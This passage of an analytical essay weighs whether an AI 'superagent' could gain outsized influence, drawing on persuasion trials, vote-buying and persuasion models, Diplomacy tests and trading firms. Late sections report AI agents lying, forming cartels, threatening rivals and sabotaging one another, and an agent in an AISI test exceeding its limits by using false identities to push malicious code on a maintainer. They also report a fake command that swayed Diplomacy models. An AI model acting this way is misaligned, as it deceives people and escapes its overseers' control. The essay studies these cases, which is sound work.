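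An earlier and larger trial, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), measured this directly by having 19 models try to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. It tested three ways of personalising. In the simplest, the model received the participant's initial rating and a written explanation of it. In another, the researchers trained models on past conversations together with such explanations and nine facts about each person, such as age, gender and party. In the last, a second model used all this information to pick the reply that seemed most likely to persuade that person.

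On average, personalisation added 0.43 points, and no method added more than 1 point. Other changes did much more.

| Change | Gain in persuasive effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Personalising | 0.4 |
| Training a model with ten times as much computation | 1.6 |
| Instructing the model to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Training a second model to pick the most persuasive replies (open models) | 2.3 |
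| Holding a conversation instead of sending one message (GPT-4o) | 2.9 |
| Using a newer version of GPT-4o | 3.5 |

Moral reframing and deep canvassing, two strategies that try to engage with a person's own values and experiences, did worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. People changed their views mostly in response to facts or apparent facts, and the same facts worked on most of them. This fits AI Impacts' suggestion that good rules of thumb about people in general are the best tools available for influencing an individual.

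Results from other experiments are mixed. In the best-known positive one, by Salvi and colleagues in 2025, some 900 people debated with GPT-4 or with another person. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) reports that GPT-4 with personal information about its opponent had 81 per cent higher odds of persuading them than a human without it. That would raise a 50 per cent chance of persuasion to 64 per cent. But the comparison changes both the persuader and the information, so it can't show how much the information contributed.

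*LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) reviews earlier work in which messages tailored by GPT-3 and GPT-4 did only modestly better than a well-written message for everyone. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports that personalised donation appeals raised more money than generic ones in one study but not in another. In both studies, appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones. An actor that misreads its target can therefore do worse by personalising, and the previous sections give many reasons why it might misread.

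Some of the disagreement may be about definitions. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) distinguishes signalling to people that a message is meant for them from matching its content to what determines their behaviour. It suggests that researchers may get different results because they use personal information in different ways.

Making a chatbot more personable doesn't reliably make it more persuasive either. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments in which a chatbot talked with people about charitable giving. The chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality changed people's trust and empathy but didn't consistently change what they gave.

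According to the best evidence, personalisation adds little when an AI tries to change someone's political opinions. This weakens the superagent argument, but there are three reasons not to treat it as a refutation.

First, the trial measured how much it helped the AI to have personal information before the conversation. With or without a profile, the AI could read the participant's replies and adapt to them. Conversation was considerably more persuasive than a single message, and some of that gain may come from this adapting, though the extra length and attention could also explain it.

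Second, a superagent might have much more than nine facts and a short explanation. A richer profile might help more, but nobody has measured how much.

Third, these trials did not involve bargaining, where information about one person probably matters more than in political debate. A seller who knows that a buyer has to close the deal by Friday can ask for a higher price, and general facts about the product would not replace that knowledge.

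A gain of 0.4 points could also matter to an actor that reaches millions of people, since personalising costs an AI almost nothing.

### Outside the experiment

Participants in both trials were paid volunteers who had agreed to a conversation. Most people would not spend 14 minutes arguing about policy with a stranger who sends 300-word messages. Hackenburg and colleagues note that for mass persuasion, the number of people who see a message can matter more than how persuasive it is. Their results also come from written conversations between strangers, so the AI's advantage may not hold against a friend, doctor or colleague whom the target already trusts.

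The effects also fade. In the 2025 trial, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In September 2026, the researchers recontacted participants in the newer experiments, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. Among the 2,782 people who answered the policy questions again, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. When participants made a new decision about donating, about four and a half months after the first, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on it.

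An AI could talk to the same person every month, as a superagent presumably would. The experiments did not test whether repetition would maintain the effect, strengthen it, or tire people out. If each new conversation only restored the original effect, the AI would have to keep having them indefinitely to maintain it.

The researchers also did not tell participants in the 2026 experiments whether they were talking to a human or an AI. People might resist more if they knew they were talking to an AI, but the evidence for this is weak so far. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a study in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Advertising may be different. *LLM-Generated Ads* mentions a study in which people often missed personalised advertisements in a chatbot's answers, but trusted the chatbot less once it disclosed them.

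Finally, the persuader gave each participant only one side of the argument. In an election or a lobbying campaign, the other side replies and can use the same AI. If both sides have equally persuasive systems and reach the same people, their efforts should largely cancel out. A superagent would then need to be more persuasive than its rivals' AI systems, not just more persuasive than a debating champion.

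## Acting on several parties at once

In most of the experiments on persuasion, one persuader worked on one person. But people often make decisions based partly on what they expect others to do, and an actor that deals with all of them can take advantage of that. Mariven mentions this only briefly, but economists have calculated what an outsider can gain by planning its dealings with several parties together. In a few simple cases, the outsider gets what it wants for almost nothing.

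### Buying a committee

Suppose five neighbours own a park and vote on whether to sell it to a developer, who needs three votes. Each neighbour would lose 1 if the sale went through, where the unit might be a thousand pounds. The developer could pay three of them slightly more than 1 each, which would cost about 3. The economist Ernesto Dal Bó (2004), in *Bribing Voters*, found a much cheaper way. (A revised version appeared as a journal article in 2007.)

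The developer promises each neighbour 0.01 for a yes vote, plus 1 if that vote is decisive, meaning the sale would have failed without it. The table shows what one neighbour gains or loses.

| Other neighbours who vote yes | This neighbour votes no | This neighbour votes yes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 (the sale fails either way) | 0 | 0.01 |
| 2 (this vote is decisive) | 0 | −1 + 1.01 = 0.01 |
| 3 or 4 (the sale goes through either way) | −1 | −1 + 0.01 = −0.99 |

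Voting yes is better by 0.01 in every row, so all five neighbours vote yes, whatever they expect the others to do. No single vote then changes the outcome, and the developer pays 0.05 for a decision that costs the neighbours 5.

A neighbour who owned the park alone would never have sold it for that price. But each of the five neighbours decides the outcome only when the other four split evenly, and the developer never has to keep the promise it made for that case. Dal Bó's example has three neighbours, but the method works for a committee of any size under any voting rule that doesn't require unanimity.

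The developer hardly needs to know what the neighbours want. If it can't tell whether a neighbour would lose 1 or 3, it can promise 5 for a decisive vote, since it doesn't expect to pay. The developer's risk is that some neighbours will vote no on principle. If two do, the other three votes become decisive and the developer owes about 15.

Dal Bó then drops his assumptions one at a time. For five neighbours, his model gives roughly these costs.

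| Situation | Cost to the developer |
|---|---|
| Open vote | almost 0 |
| Open vote, and each neighbour loses a further 0.2 by voting yes | 0.8 |
| Secret ballot | 3 |
| Unanimity | 5 |

The further loss of 0.2 could be shame, or the anger of constituents who see how their representative voted. The developer has to compensate a neighbour who votes yes for this loss whether or not the vote is decisive. It needs to compensate only four neighbours, because with four yes votes nobody is decisive. In a secret ballot the developer learns whether the sale went through but not whose vote decided it, so it must pay three neighbours in full. If the sale requires a unanimous vote, every yes vote is decisive.

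Dal Bó uses these results to explain why citizens vote in secret while legislators usually vote openly. Citizens answer to nobody for their votes, so secrecy protects them better. Legislators who answer to well-informed constituents may be just as expensive to buy in an open vote as in a secret one, and open voting lets constituents remove the corrupt ones. A secret ballot doesn't stop every harmful purchase. A developer who gained 4 from the sale could still pay 3 and impose a loss of 5.

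In the model, the neighbours can't protect themselves just by talking to each other. Even if all five agree to vote no, each can still gain 0.01 by breaking the agreement. In real life, few people would betray their neighbours for so little, and neighbours who vote together every month can punish anyone who breaks an agreement the next time. The neighbours could also sign a contract requiring anyone who votes yes to pay the others. Dal Bó suggests that political parties do something similar when they discipline their members.

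The neighbours must also believe the developer will pay, although no court would enforce a bribe. Dal Bó assumes they do, and mentions that a company dealing with many committees over decades might keep its word to protect its reputation. But if the company never has to pay, it has no chance to show that it would. The developer could also no longer buy the vote for free if a second outsider offered money for votes against, though Dal Bó notes that the first may keep its advantage if getting involved costs the second anything.

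No one knows how often people have used this method. Dal Bó offers it as one possible explanation of why some American interest groups receive political benefits worth around 10,000 times what they spend on influence. Other explanations would fit equally well, such as that the groups would have received the benefits anyway. *Bribing Voters* gives no example of an outsider capturing a committee this way.

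According to *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying*, testimony in the jury-tampering case against the American union leader Jimmy Hoffa suggests that he tried to convince jurors he had already bought the jury. A juror who believes this expects his own vote to make little difference, so he will sell it for less. In the paper's example with three jurors, bribing all of them lowers the price of each vote for this reason.

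### Different messages for different voters

An outsider with no money to offer may still influence what the members of a committee know. In 2011 the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow analysed how much someone can influence a listener by choosing what evidence to produce, even if the listener knows exactly how it was produced. *Persuading Strategic Voters* (Kerman, Herings and Karos, 2020) extends this analysis to a vote.

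In one example, a government wants a committee of three to approve a ban on cars on certain days, and two votes are enough. Everyone starts out thinking the ban has a 30 per cent chance of doing good, and a member votes for it only if that chance rises to at least 50 per cent. The government can commission research and decide how biased it will be, but it must then stick to that design, which the members know.

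If 6 of 20 such proposals would do good and 14 would do harm, honest research leads the committee to approve the 6 good ones, or 30 per cent. Biased research can report favourably on all 6 good proposals and on 6 of the harmful ones. A member who reads a favourable report then knows that the proposal has exactly a one-half chance of being good, and votes yes. The committee approves 12 of the 20, or 60 per cent. With any more bias, the chance would fall below one half and the reports would no longer persuade members.

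This limit applies to each member separately. Over the 20 proposals, the government can mislead each of the three members 6 times, for a total of 18 misleading messages. A public report misleads all three members about each harmful proposal that passes, although misleading two would be enough. If the government instead writes to the members privately, it can mislead two of them each time, chosen at random, and tell the third the truth. The 18 messages are then enough to pass 9 harmful proposals. With the 6 good ones, the committee approves 15 of the 20, or 75 per cent.

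The advantage grows with the size of the electorate. With 101 voters, the government can send 606 misleading messages and needs 51 to pass each harmful proposal, so nearly 12 harmful proposals pass and the total is 89 per cent. In very large electorates, the total approaches 90 per cent.

Privacy alone doesn't produce this gain. If the government commissions a separate biased study for each member without coordinating them, it misleads each member as often as before, but independently of the others. Sometimes it misleads only one member, which is too few to change the vote, and sometimes all three, which is one more than it needs. The committee then approves 58 per cent, slightly fewer than with a public report. With 101 voters, uncoordinated messages do much worse, because they seldom mislead 51 voters at once.

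| Government's method | Approved by 3 members | Approved by 101 voters |
|---|---|---|
| Honest research | 30% | 30% |
| Separate private messages without coordination | 58% | 35% |
| One biased public report | 60% | 60% |
| Coordinated private messages | 75% | 89% |

Whether private messages work better than public ones depends on what the sender can do with them. Arieli and Babichenko (2019), in *Private Bayesian persuasion*, work out the best private messages for a sender who wants people to adopt a product and whose gain from each further adopter rises or falls as more people adopt. Wang (2015), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Multiple Receivers*, models a committee and finds that the sender never does better with private messages than with public ones and may do worse.

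Members can defeat the plan by comparing their messages. All three receive a favourable message if the proposal is good, but only two or none do if it is harmful. If all three compare, they learn which it is, and the committee approves only the 30 per cent of proposals that would do good. If only two compare, it approves 45 per cent. A single public report would win approval for 60 per cent, so the government does best to publish one if it expects the members to talk.

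Haghtalab, Qiao and Yang (2024), in *Leakage-Robust Bayesian Persuasion*, study how much a sender loses by designing messages that still work when some of them leak. If each additional person persuaded is worth more to the sender than the last, protecting against k leaked messages per person can reduce the sender's gain by a factor that grows like 2 to the power k. In some of these cases, private messages achieve no more than a public one once the number of leaks per person is on the order of the logarithm of the number of people, or roughly 20 for a million people. If each additional person is worth less than the last, the factor grows only in proportion to k.

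When several people leak their messages to a single other person, the sender loses little on average, but it can lose much more when the leaks are public. A majority vote fits neither of the paper's main cases, because the vote that completes the majority provides all the value and later votes add none. The example with three members suggests that coordinated messages to a small committee are particularly fragile.

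A shrewd voter can also resist the government's plan without talking to the others. A member who receives a favourable message has the deciding vote only when the ban is harmful, because a good ban gets three yes votes anyway, so that member should vote no. Kerman and colleagues show that the government can prevent this by misleading one more person than it needs, so that nobody ever has the deciding vote. With three members, this means misleading all of them, which works no better than a public report, and the ban passes 60 per cent of the time. With 101 voters, misleading one extra person barely lowers the rate, which is still 88 per cent.

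Mariven's ten variants of a cold email also depend on the recipients not comparing them, but the government's plan requires knowing much more, including what each member believes and what would change that member's mind. Earlier sections gave reasons to doubt that anyone can infer this reliably. On the other hand, the model assumes that members know how biased their information is. A sender whose audience trusts it too much could do better until the audience found out.

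### Customers who cannot coordinate

Companies can exploit the same kind of dependence among their customers. In 1991 Eric Rasmusen, Mark Ramseyer and John Wiley explained how a supplier might use exclusive contracts to keep a cheaper rival out of the market. Suppose three shops buy from the supplier. A rival would save each shop 10 but needs at least two customers to cover its costs. Keeping the rival out is worth 24 to the supplier, so it can't afford the 30 needed to compensate all three shops. But it can pay two shops 10 each to sign exclusive contracts, which leaves the rival with only one possible customer.

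It may not have to. A shop that expects the other two to sign also expects the rival to stay away whether or not it signs, so it might as well sign for a token payment. If all three shops think this way, they all sign and each loses 10.

Here talking to each other does help the shops, because the supplier succeeds only if they fail to coordinate. If they agree to refuse, none of them gains by breaking the agreement, since a shop that signed alone would be stuck with the expensive supplier while the other two bought from the rival.

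In 2000 Ilya Segal and Michael Whinston showed that the supplier can do better by treating its customers differently or approaching them in turn. Suppose it approaches the shops one at a time. If the first refuses, the supplier can still pay the other two 10 each and make a profit. The first shop would then lose 10 and receive nothing, so it signs for a token payment. The supplier now needs only one more signature. If the second shop refuses, the supplier can pay the third 10, so the second also signs for a token payment. The supplier keeps the rival out for almost nothing because, as with the park, it could make the larger payments but never has to.

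The shops can escape if they bind themselves to act together, for example through a joint buying group, before the supplier reaches the first of them. The rival could also make its own offers, though the argument assumes it can't do so yet. Competition law limits exclusive contracts in many countries, so courts may not enforce the supplier's contracts. Still, the order of the visits matters a great deal, and the shops may not notice it because each sees only its own offer.

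### The Medici

Historical examples are richer than these models but prove less. In 1993 the social scientists John Padgett and Christopher Ansell published a study of how the Medici came to dominate Florence. They reconstructed the marriages, business partnerships and other ties among the city's leading families in the decades before Cosimo de' Medici took control in 1434.

The families that opposed the Medici had married one another so often that several of them had a claim to lead. The Medici's supporters had few ties to one another and reached each other mainly through the Medici. The Medici also tended to marry into one group of families and do business with another. When the two sides confronted each other in 1434, the opponents hesitated and the Medici's supporters gathered quickly.

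Cosimo said little in public about his aims. A borrower could see a loan from him as a business deal, while the borrower's relatives saw a favour and everyone else saw a service to the city. Padgett and Ansell call this "robust action": moves that make sense in several relationships at once and commit the person who makes them to very little. Mariven imagines an AI acting in a similar way, with a single action that serves several aims and keeps options open.

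In Padgett and Ansell's account, the network grew out of earlier conflicts and not from any design of Cosimo's, but he was shrewd enough to use it when he found himself at its centre. They also studied a family that won. Families in other cities may have held similar positions and lost, in which case the position would explain less than it seems to.

The Medici's position depended on their supporters having little to do with one another, just as the government's plan depends on its committee members having little to do with one another. The Medici's position would have weakened if their supporters had begun to deal with one another directly.

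### Too many coalitions

The number of possible coalitions doubles with each party added, so an actor soon cannot plan for all of them. Ten parties can form about a thousand coalitions, 30 about a billion, and 100 more than 10³⁰, which no computer could check one by one. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more parties.

The voting examples avoid this problem because all the voters are alike and only the number of yes votes matters, so 101 voters produce just 102 possible results. Real ministries, companies and families differ, and an offer to one often changes what another will accept. Negotiators cope by grouping the parties into a few blocs, but this loses some of the detail that a superagent is supposed to exploit.

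A superagent would therefore have its clearest advantage in negotiations among perhaps ten to thirty parties, which is too many for a person to think through but few enough for a computer. With more parties, it too would have to simplify, though perhaps less than people do. It would also need to know what each party wants, because evaluating a billion coalitions is of little use if the estimates of what the parties want are wrong.

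### AI systems in Diplomacy

Diplomacy, a board game about Europe before the First World War, has been the main test of how machines deal with several parties. Seven players move armies and fleets. They negotiate in private between moves, then all reveal their orders at once, and they are free to break any promise. Because no unit is stronger than another, a player makes progress mostly by persuading others to support an attack.

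In 2022 Meta's program Cicero played 40 games against people in an anonymous online league. It scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top tenth of players with more than one game. One part of the program predicted what all seven players would do and planned Cicero's moves, and a small language model wrote messages to suit the plan.

*Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) cites a later analysis which found that Cicero owed its success mainly to better strategy and much less to its communication. That fits Mariven's idea better than a talent for persuasion would, since planning the moves meant predicting seven players together. But a Diplomacy player can see every unit and knows every legal move, and a politician has neither advantage.

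Cicero had learned from many human games of Diplomacy, but Duffy and colleagues built software that lets ordinary language models play without special training. In their main test, each model played France in 20 games against six copies of the same small model, Devstral-Small. Larger models did better, but 6 to 14 per cent of the models' orders broke the rules.

The two best models were OpenAI's o3 and Kimi-K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Without negotiation, o3 led by 3.1 points. Each point represents one more captured supply centre or one more year of survival. With negotiation, its lead was only 0.65 points, which could easily be chance. o3 was good at staying on friendly terms with the other powers even when it had a large army, but Duffy and colleagues suspect that this held it back by making it reluctant to take territory from its allies.

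If they are right, an actor can handle several relationships well without profiting from them. An actor without Mariven's "uninhibitedness" may gain friends but lose the opportunity to exploit them. The evidence is weak, though. With 20 games in each set-up, the drop from 3.1 to 0.65 may be partly chance, and six copies of one small model are a poor substitute for six different opponents.

Duffy and colleagues also tested persuasion in a position where every other power regarded Turkey as an enemy. They told the model playing Turkey to win the others over in a single round of messages. Lies and sincere apologies worked much better than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness. A fake command that the other models had supposedly been built to obey worked about as often as the best honest or dishonest persuasion, but changed their attitude more than twice as much.

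All of these trials targeted one small model, Mistral-Small. The result may be weak evidence about people, but it matters if companies and governments let AI agents negotiate for them. An actor that found one such weakness could use it on every party that relied on the same model, without needing to understand their separate interests.

Instructions also made a large difference. When Duffy and colleagues rewrote the prompts to encourage attacks, Devstral-Small, playing as France, went from winning 3 games in 10 to winning 9 in 10. Low scores in such games may therefore reflect poor instructions more than a lack of ability. Stronger models have also appeared since these 2025 tests.

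### Beyond board games

Newer tests are closer to politics and business. *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (2026) bases its games on real negotiations. *Digital Pantheon* (2026) simulates the talks that form a Belgian government, in which several parties have to agree on a common programme. Each AI agent speaks for one party and draws on its manifesto. The researchers trace every clause of the simulated agreement to a party and its manifesto, and compare the agreement with the one the real parties adopted.

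In the simulation, clauses that clearly came from a manifesto reportedly tended to appear in the real agreement too. An actor could use such a simulation to rehearse a negotiation. But manifestos are public, and a clause that a party has promised its voters is easy to predict. It is harder to predict which promises the party will give up, and for what. To do that, a simulation would need to correctly model how each party responds to the others' concessions, over talks that can last for months in Belgium.

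In Vending-Bench Arena, AI agents run competing vending-machine businesses in a simulation. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, reports that Anthropic's Claude lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic attributed this behaviour to training for business tasks and training to withstand hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left both out of Claude Opus 4.8's training.

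A cartel is a simple example of acting on several parties at once. Competitors who agree to raise prices all gain at their customers' expense, as long as none of them undercuts the rest. The simulation shows that AI agents can find such agreements and sometimes make them. It doesn't show that they do this better than human sellers, who have formed cartels for centuries. The effect of the training suggests that developers can influence how ruthlessly an agent deals with others, though some might want a tough negotiator for commercial reasons.

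In another Anthropic experiment that Anderson describes, several Claude agents shared a body of software, and each had orders to convert it to a different programming language. They could have compared their instructions and asked their employer which one was right, but they tried to stop one another instead, in some cases by sabotage. This was far from the smooth coordination that the superagent argument assumes.

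Anderson, who works on research strategy at the Cooperative AI Foundation, says that developers' published safety reports contain hardly any tests of several agents together. Vending-Bench Arena is the only one, apart from some basic tests for Claude Opus 5. Nobody has published a measurement of how much better an AI system does when it handles several people jointly than when it handles the same people one at a time. That comparison would directly test the fourth link of the argument, just as the experiments with and without personal information tested the value of knowing one person.

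### One agent posing as several people

In July 2026 an AI agent treated a real person in a way that recalls Hoffa's approach to jurors. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well several models could solve a cybersecurity exercise, and had given them access to the open internet and switched off the developers' misuse filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions.

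In the most serious case, an agent tried to get a public software project to accept malicious code. It created several false identities and used them to press one of the project's maintainers to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no real-world harm from any of the actions and says it contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

In this case one actor sent messages to one person under several names, whereas private persuasion sends different messages to people who believe they are hearing the same thing. Each name looks like a separate piece of evidence that the code is sound, but several endorsements from a single source provide no more evidence than one, as with any signals that share a cause. A maintainer who suspects this can discount all of them together. But such endorsements take little effort to produce, and many projects depend on a few volunteers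 who don't have time to check who everyone is.

Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. AISI thinks the deception arose from the agent's persistence in pursuing a difficult task. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the agent believe it couldn't solve the exercise without going beyond its limits. But agents also misbehaved in runs where the instructions were correct. AISI can't yet say whether the agent understood it was dealing with real people.

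The agents also cooperated without permission, although AISI meant to keep their tests separate. One left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind.

A single refused attempt shows little about how often such pressure would work. AISI warns against reading too much into a few events under unusual conditions. It also says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow, and that people's vigilance rather than any technical barrier made the difference.

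## Trading firms as a test of the claim

Quantitative trading firms, which use computers to find small patterns in prices and trade on them, already do much of what Mariven describes. For decades they have combined thousands of weak signals and acted in many markets at once, with a great deal of money at stake. Their record shows how much power these methods bring in practice.

### Skill and the number of bets

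In 1989 the investment researcher Richard Grinold published what he called the fundamental law of active management. It concerns a fund's information ratio, which is its average return above a benchmark, such as a stock index, divided by the standard deviation of that excess return. Approximately,

information ratio = IC × √N

where N is the number of independent bets the fund makes in a year. IC, the information coefficient, measures skill as the correlation between the fund's forecasts and what then happens.

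If each bet has a standard deviation of σ, a forecaster with this skill earns IC × σ per bet on average. Over N independent bets, the total averages N × IC × σ, but its standard deviation is only √N × σ because gains and losses partly cancel. Dividing the average by the standard deviation gives the law's formula, IC × √N.

Someone with a skill of 0.02 who forecasts only whether a price will go up or down would be right just 51 per cent of the time. Yet 2,500 independent bets a year at that skill give a ratio of 0.02 × √2,500 = 1.0, and 10,000 give 2.0. If yearly results follow a normal distribution, a fund with a ratio of 1.0 falls behind its benchmark about one year in six, and one with a ratio of 2.0 about one year in 44. This is a clear example of Mariven's idea, since the fund is not impressive at any single forecast.

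Independence is the difficult condition, because correlation limits the gain from adding bets in the same way it limits the gain from adding signals. If each pair of bets has a correlation of only 0.01, 10,000 bets are worth about 99 independent ones, and the information ratio drops from 2.0 to 0.2. *Information Ratio of Factor Based Alpha* (Kraut, Michaud and Michaud, 2005) shows that when returns depend on a few common factors, the ratio has an upper bound no matter how many different stocks the fund holds.

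Skill also changes over time. *Active Risk and Information Ratio* proposes dividing the average IC by its standard deviation, as a more consistent estimate of the information ratio than Grinold's. If a fund's IC averages 0.02 with a year-to-year standard deviation of 0.02, its information ratio cannot exceed 1.0, however many bets it makes. With 10,000 bets, it is about 0.9.

### The Medallion fund

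The most successful example on record is the Medallion fund of Renaissance Technologies, an American firm founded by the mathematician and former codebreaker Jim Simons. Gregory Zuckerman's 2019 book *The Man Who Solved the Market* published its results, which the finance professor Bradford Cornell then analysed. The fund's returns averaged 66 per cent a year before fees from 1988 to 2018, with no losing year, according to Institutional Investor's *Famed Medallion Fund Stretches Explanation to the Limit Professor Claims*. After fees it had one losing year, according to Bloomberg Businessweek.

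Luck cannot plausibly explain 31 years without a losing year. If a losing year means falling behind the benchmark, a fund with an information ratio of 1.0 would have about one chance in 200 of such a run. With a ratio of 2.0, the chance would be about one in two.

Outsiders know much less about how Medallion did it. It held thousands of short-term positions, betting on both rises and falls, according to LeCompte's summary of Cornell's paper. That fits Grinold's law, but Renaissance keeps most of its methods secret, so outsiders can't tell how much of its success came from breadth and how much from unusually good signals.

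LeCompte also reports the paper's figure that 100 dollars invested in 1988 would have grown to 398.7 million by 2018, before fees. No investor could have earned this return on a large sum. At the same rate, 20 million dollars would have become about 80 trillion, nearly as much as the world produces in a year. Medallion is open only to Renaissance's employees and a few other people connected to the firm. The 7 Circles' *Renaissance*, a blog post and a weak source, adds that the firm returned outsiders' money in 1993 or 2003 (accounts differ), and that large yearly payouts seem to keep the fund the same size.

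### Why the gains stop growing

A fund that earns 66 per cent a year would normally want to keep its profits invested, but one reason not to is that its own trades move prices. Suppose a signal predicts that a share will rise by 0.20 per cent by tomorrow, and every £1 million the fund spends raises the average price it pays by 0.02 per cent. Spending £1 million earns £1,800. Spending £5 million earns £5,000, the most this signal can yield, and spending £10 million earns nothing.

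A signal earns less when rivals also find it. If a second firm also spends five million, the two together push the price up by the full 0.20 per cent and neither earns anything. Firms therefore guard their signals closely. Jane Street, one of the largest trading firms, sued the investment firm Millennium over what it called unauthorised use of its Indian options strategies.

Firms that hold similar positions can also lose money together. In the second week of August 2007, many funds that used computers to pick American shares lost heavily within days, although the stock market as a whole ended the week little changed. Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology later simulated a simple strategy of this kind, which lost money for three days and recovered most of it on the fourth. They suspected that at least one large fund had sold its positions quickly, which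 moved prices against every fund with similar holdings and made those funds sell too. Because the funds' holdings were secret, this remained a hypothesis. If it is right, bets that had looked independent for years were connected because the same funds held them.

Jane Street had a similar experience in July 2026, its first losing month since 2016, when it lost 15 billion dollars. According to IBTimes UK's *Jane Street Still on Record Pace After $15 Billion July Loss*, part of the loss came from its exposure to a hedge fund that had to sell most of its portfolio when AI shares fell. Jane Street also lost money on Asian shares unrelated to AI, and its usual protective trades failed.

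Even so, it took in more than 40 billion dollars in net trading revenue in the first seven months of 2026, more than in all of 2025. Price impact limits what a firm can earn from one signal in one market, but it is much less of a limit on a firm that keeps finding new signals and entering new markets.

### The Jane Street case in India

In July 2025 India's market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), accused Jane Street of manipulating share prices to profit in a different market. The firm denies it, and no tribunal has yet decided who is right. SEBI set out its case in a 105-page interim order, which the National Stock Exchange of India circulated to its members in *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025).

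The case involves Bank Nifty, an index of 12 Indian bank shares, and options on it, which are contracts whose value depends on the index's level on a set day. A "put" option gains value when the index falls, and a "call" gains value when it rises. On the day options expire, the options market is much larger than the market in the shares. On 17 January 2024, turnover in Bank Nifty options was 353 times turnover in the bank shares, after converting the options into an equivalent amount of shares. More than 1.6 million people and firms traded the options, while 4,675 traded shares in all three of the largest banks.

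SEBI describes Jane Street's trading that day as follows, with amounts converted at 85 rupees to the dollar. Futures are agreements to trade at a fixed price on a later date.

| Time | Bank shares and futures | Index options |
|---|---|---|
| 9.15 to 11.47 | Bought about $510 million | Built a position of about $3.8 billion that would gain if the index fell |
| 11.49 to 15.30 | Sold nearly all of it, at a loss | Closed part of the position and let the rest expire at a profit |

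According to SEBI, the morning's buying held up the index, which made puts cheap and calls expensive. Jane Street bought the puts and sold the calls, then helped push the index down by selling its shares. It made about 87 million dollars on Bank Nifty options that day. SEBI alleges that the firm manipulated the market on 21 days in all, either by this method or by trading heavily towards the close, and unlawfully gained about 570 million dollars. The firm made 4.3 billion dollars in total from trading in India in a little over two years, according to Fortune (2025).

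If SEBI is right, this resembles the superagent argument more closely than Medallion does, because one set of purchases moved the shares and also changed what a much larger group of people would pay for something else. Those people watched the index, but most did not trade the shares and could not easily see who was moving it.

Jane Street says it was doing ordinary index arbitrage, which means buying the shares or the options, whichever is cheaper, and selling the other until the gap closes. An arbitrageur normally keeps the two sides about equal, so that movements in the index cancel out. By SEBI's figures, the options side that morning was 7.3 times as large as the other, so most of it stood to gain if the index fell. Arbitrage alone does not explain an imbalance that large, but this doesn't prove manipulation, since a firm may combine arbitrage with an honest bet that prices will drop.

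SEBI's evidence that the firm moved prices is harder to interpret. While it was buying, Jane Street made 15 to 25 per cent of all purchases by value in most of the bank shares. The index rose by 1.3 per cent in the first eight minutes, but it had just opened 3.2 per cent down after its largest bank reported disappointing results, and might have recovered a little anyway. SEBI also adds up the price changes at each of the firm's trades. For ICICI Bank, whose shares cost about 990 rupees, the total is a rise of 1,653 rupees, against a fall of 1,659 for everyone else's trades. Such totals show who was buying eagerly, but not where the price would have been without Jane Street.

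SEBI also chose the days in its case mainly from the 30 on which the firm earned most from Bank Nifty options. The options would have paid off on those days whether or not anyone manipulated the index. SEBI accepts that profits alone do not prove manipulation and relies on the pattern of trades.

Jane Street's lawyers told the Securities Appellate Tribunal in October 2026 that the bank shares had sometimes moved in the opposite direction to the firm's trades, according to Tiwari's *Jane Street should explain trading strategies, Sebi tells SAT in hearing*. The firm also points to two reviews from late 2024, one by the stock exchange and one by SEBI's own surveillance department. Neither found proof that the firm's trades had moved the index to benefit its options, according to Mint's *SAT to pass order in Jane Street ‘manipulation’ case on 21 October*. But the exchange, on SEBI's instructions,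 cautioned the firm in February 2025, and SEBI says the firm resumed manipulative trading in May.

SEBI barred Jane Street from Indian markets and lifted the ban about two weeks later, after the firm paid the disputed sum into a blocked account. Its counsel has told the tribunal that SEBI would "probably" drop the order if the firm could explain its trades. The current appeal concerns only which documents SEBI must hand over. The tribunal has heard the arguments and will rule later, according to Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal*.

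Jane Street makes its money from information other people reveal, but it also revealed information about itself in its court dispute with Millennium. SEBI began its inquiry after reading press reports about that dispute.

### AI agents that trade on their own

Medallion and Jane Street rely on large teams of specialists. If an AI agent could do the same work on its own, anyone could buy that ability. In 2025, researchers began seriously testing whether agents can do this.

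Some early results looked promising. In *StockBench* (2025), models managed portfolios for four months, and most beat the 0.4 per cent return from holding the shares. Several returned more than 2 per cent. *When Agents Trade* (2025) found that agents often beat a buy-and-hold strategy in live trading, but the results varied widely. The same agent lost 39 per cent on Tesla shares when it ran on GPT-4.1 and gained 22 per cent on Gemini 2.0 Flash. In *LiveTradeBench* (2025), a 50-day live test, models that did well in one market did not necessarily do well in another.

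*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) reports that small leads in such tests mean very little. Two runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed, the number used to generate its random choices, ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. With that much noise, it would take more than 40 runs of each model to show that one is 2 points better than another.

Wang separated what the agents earned from the general type of stocks they held ("beta") from what they earned by choosing well ("alpha"), and found that the earnings were mostly beta. The agents bought the stocks with the most positive news, but earned just as much when Wang removed the headlines. They followed orders reliably, though. Adding one rule about holding cash cut the share of money an agent kept in stocks by 30 percentage points, and did so in all six comparisons.

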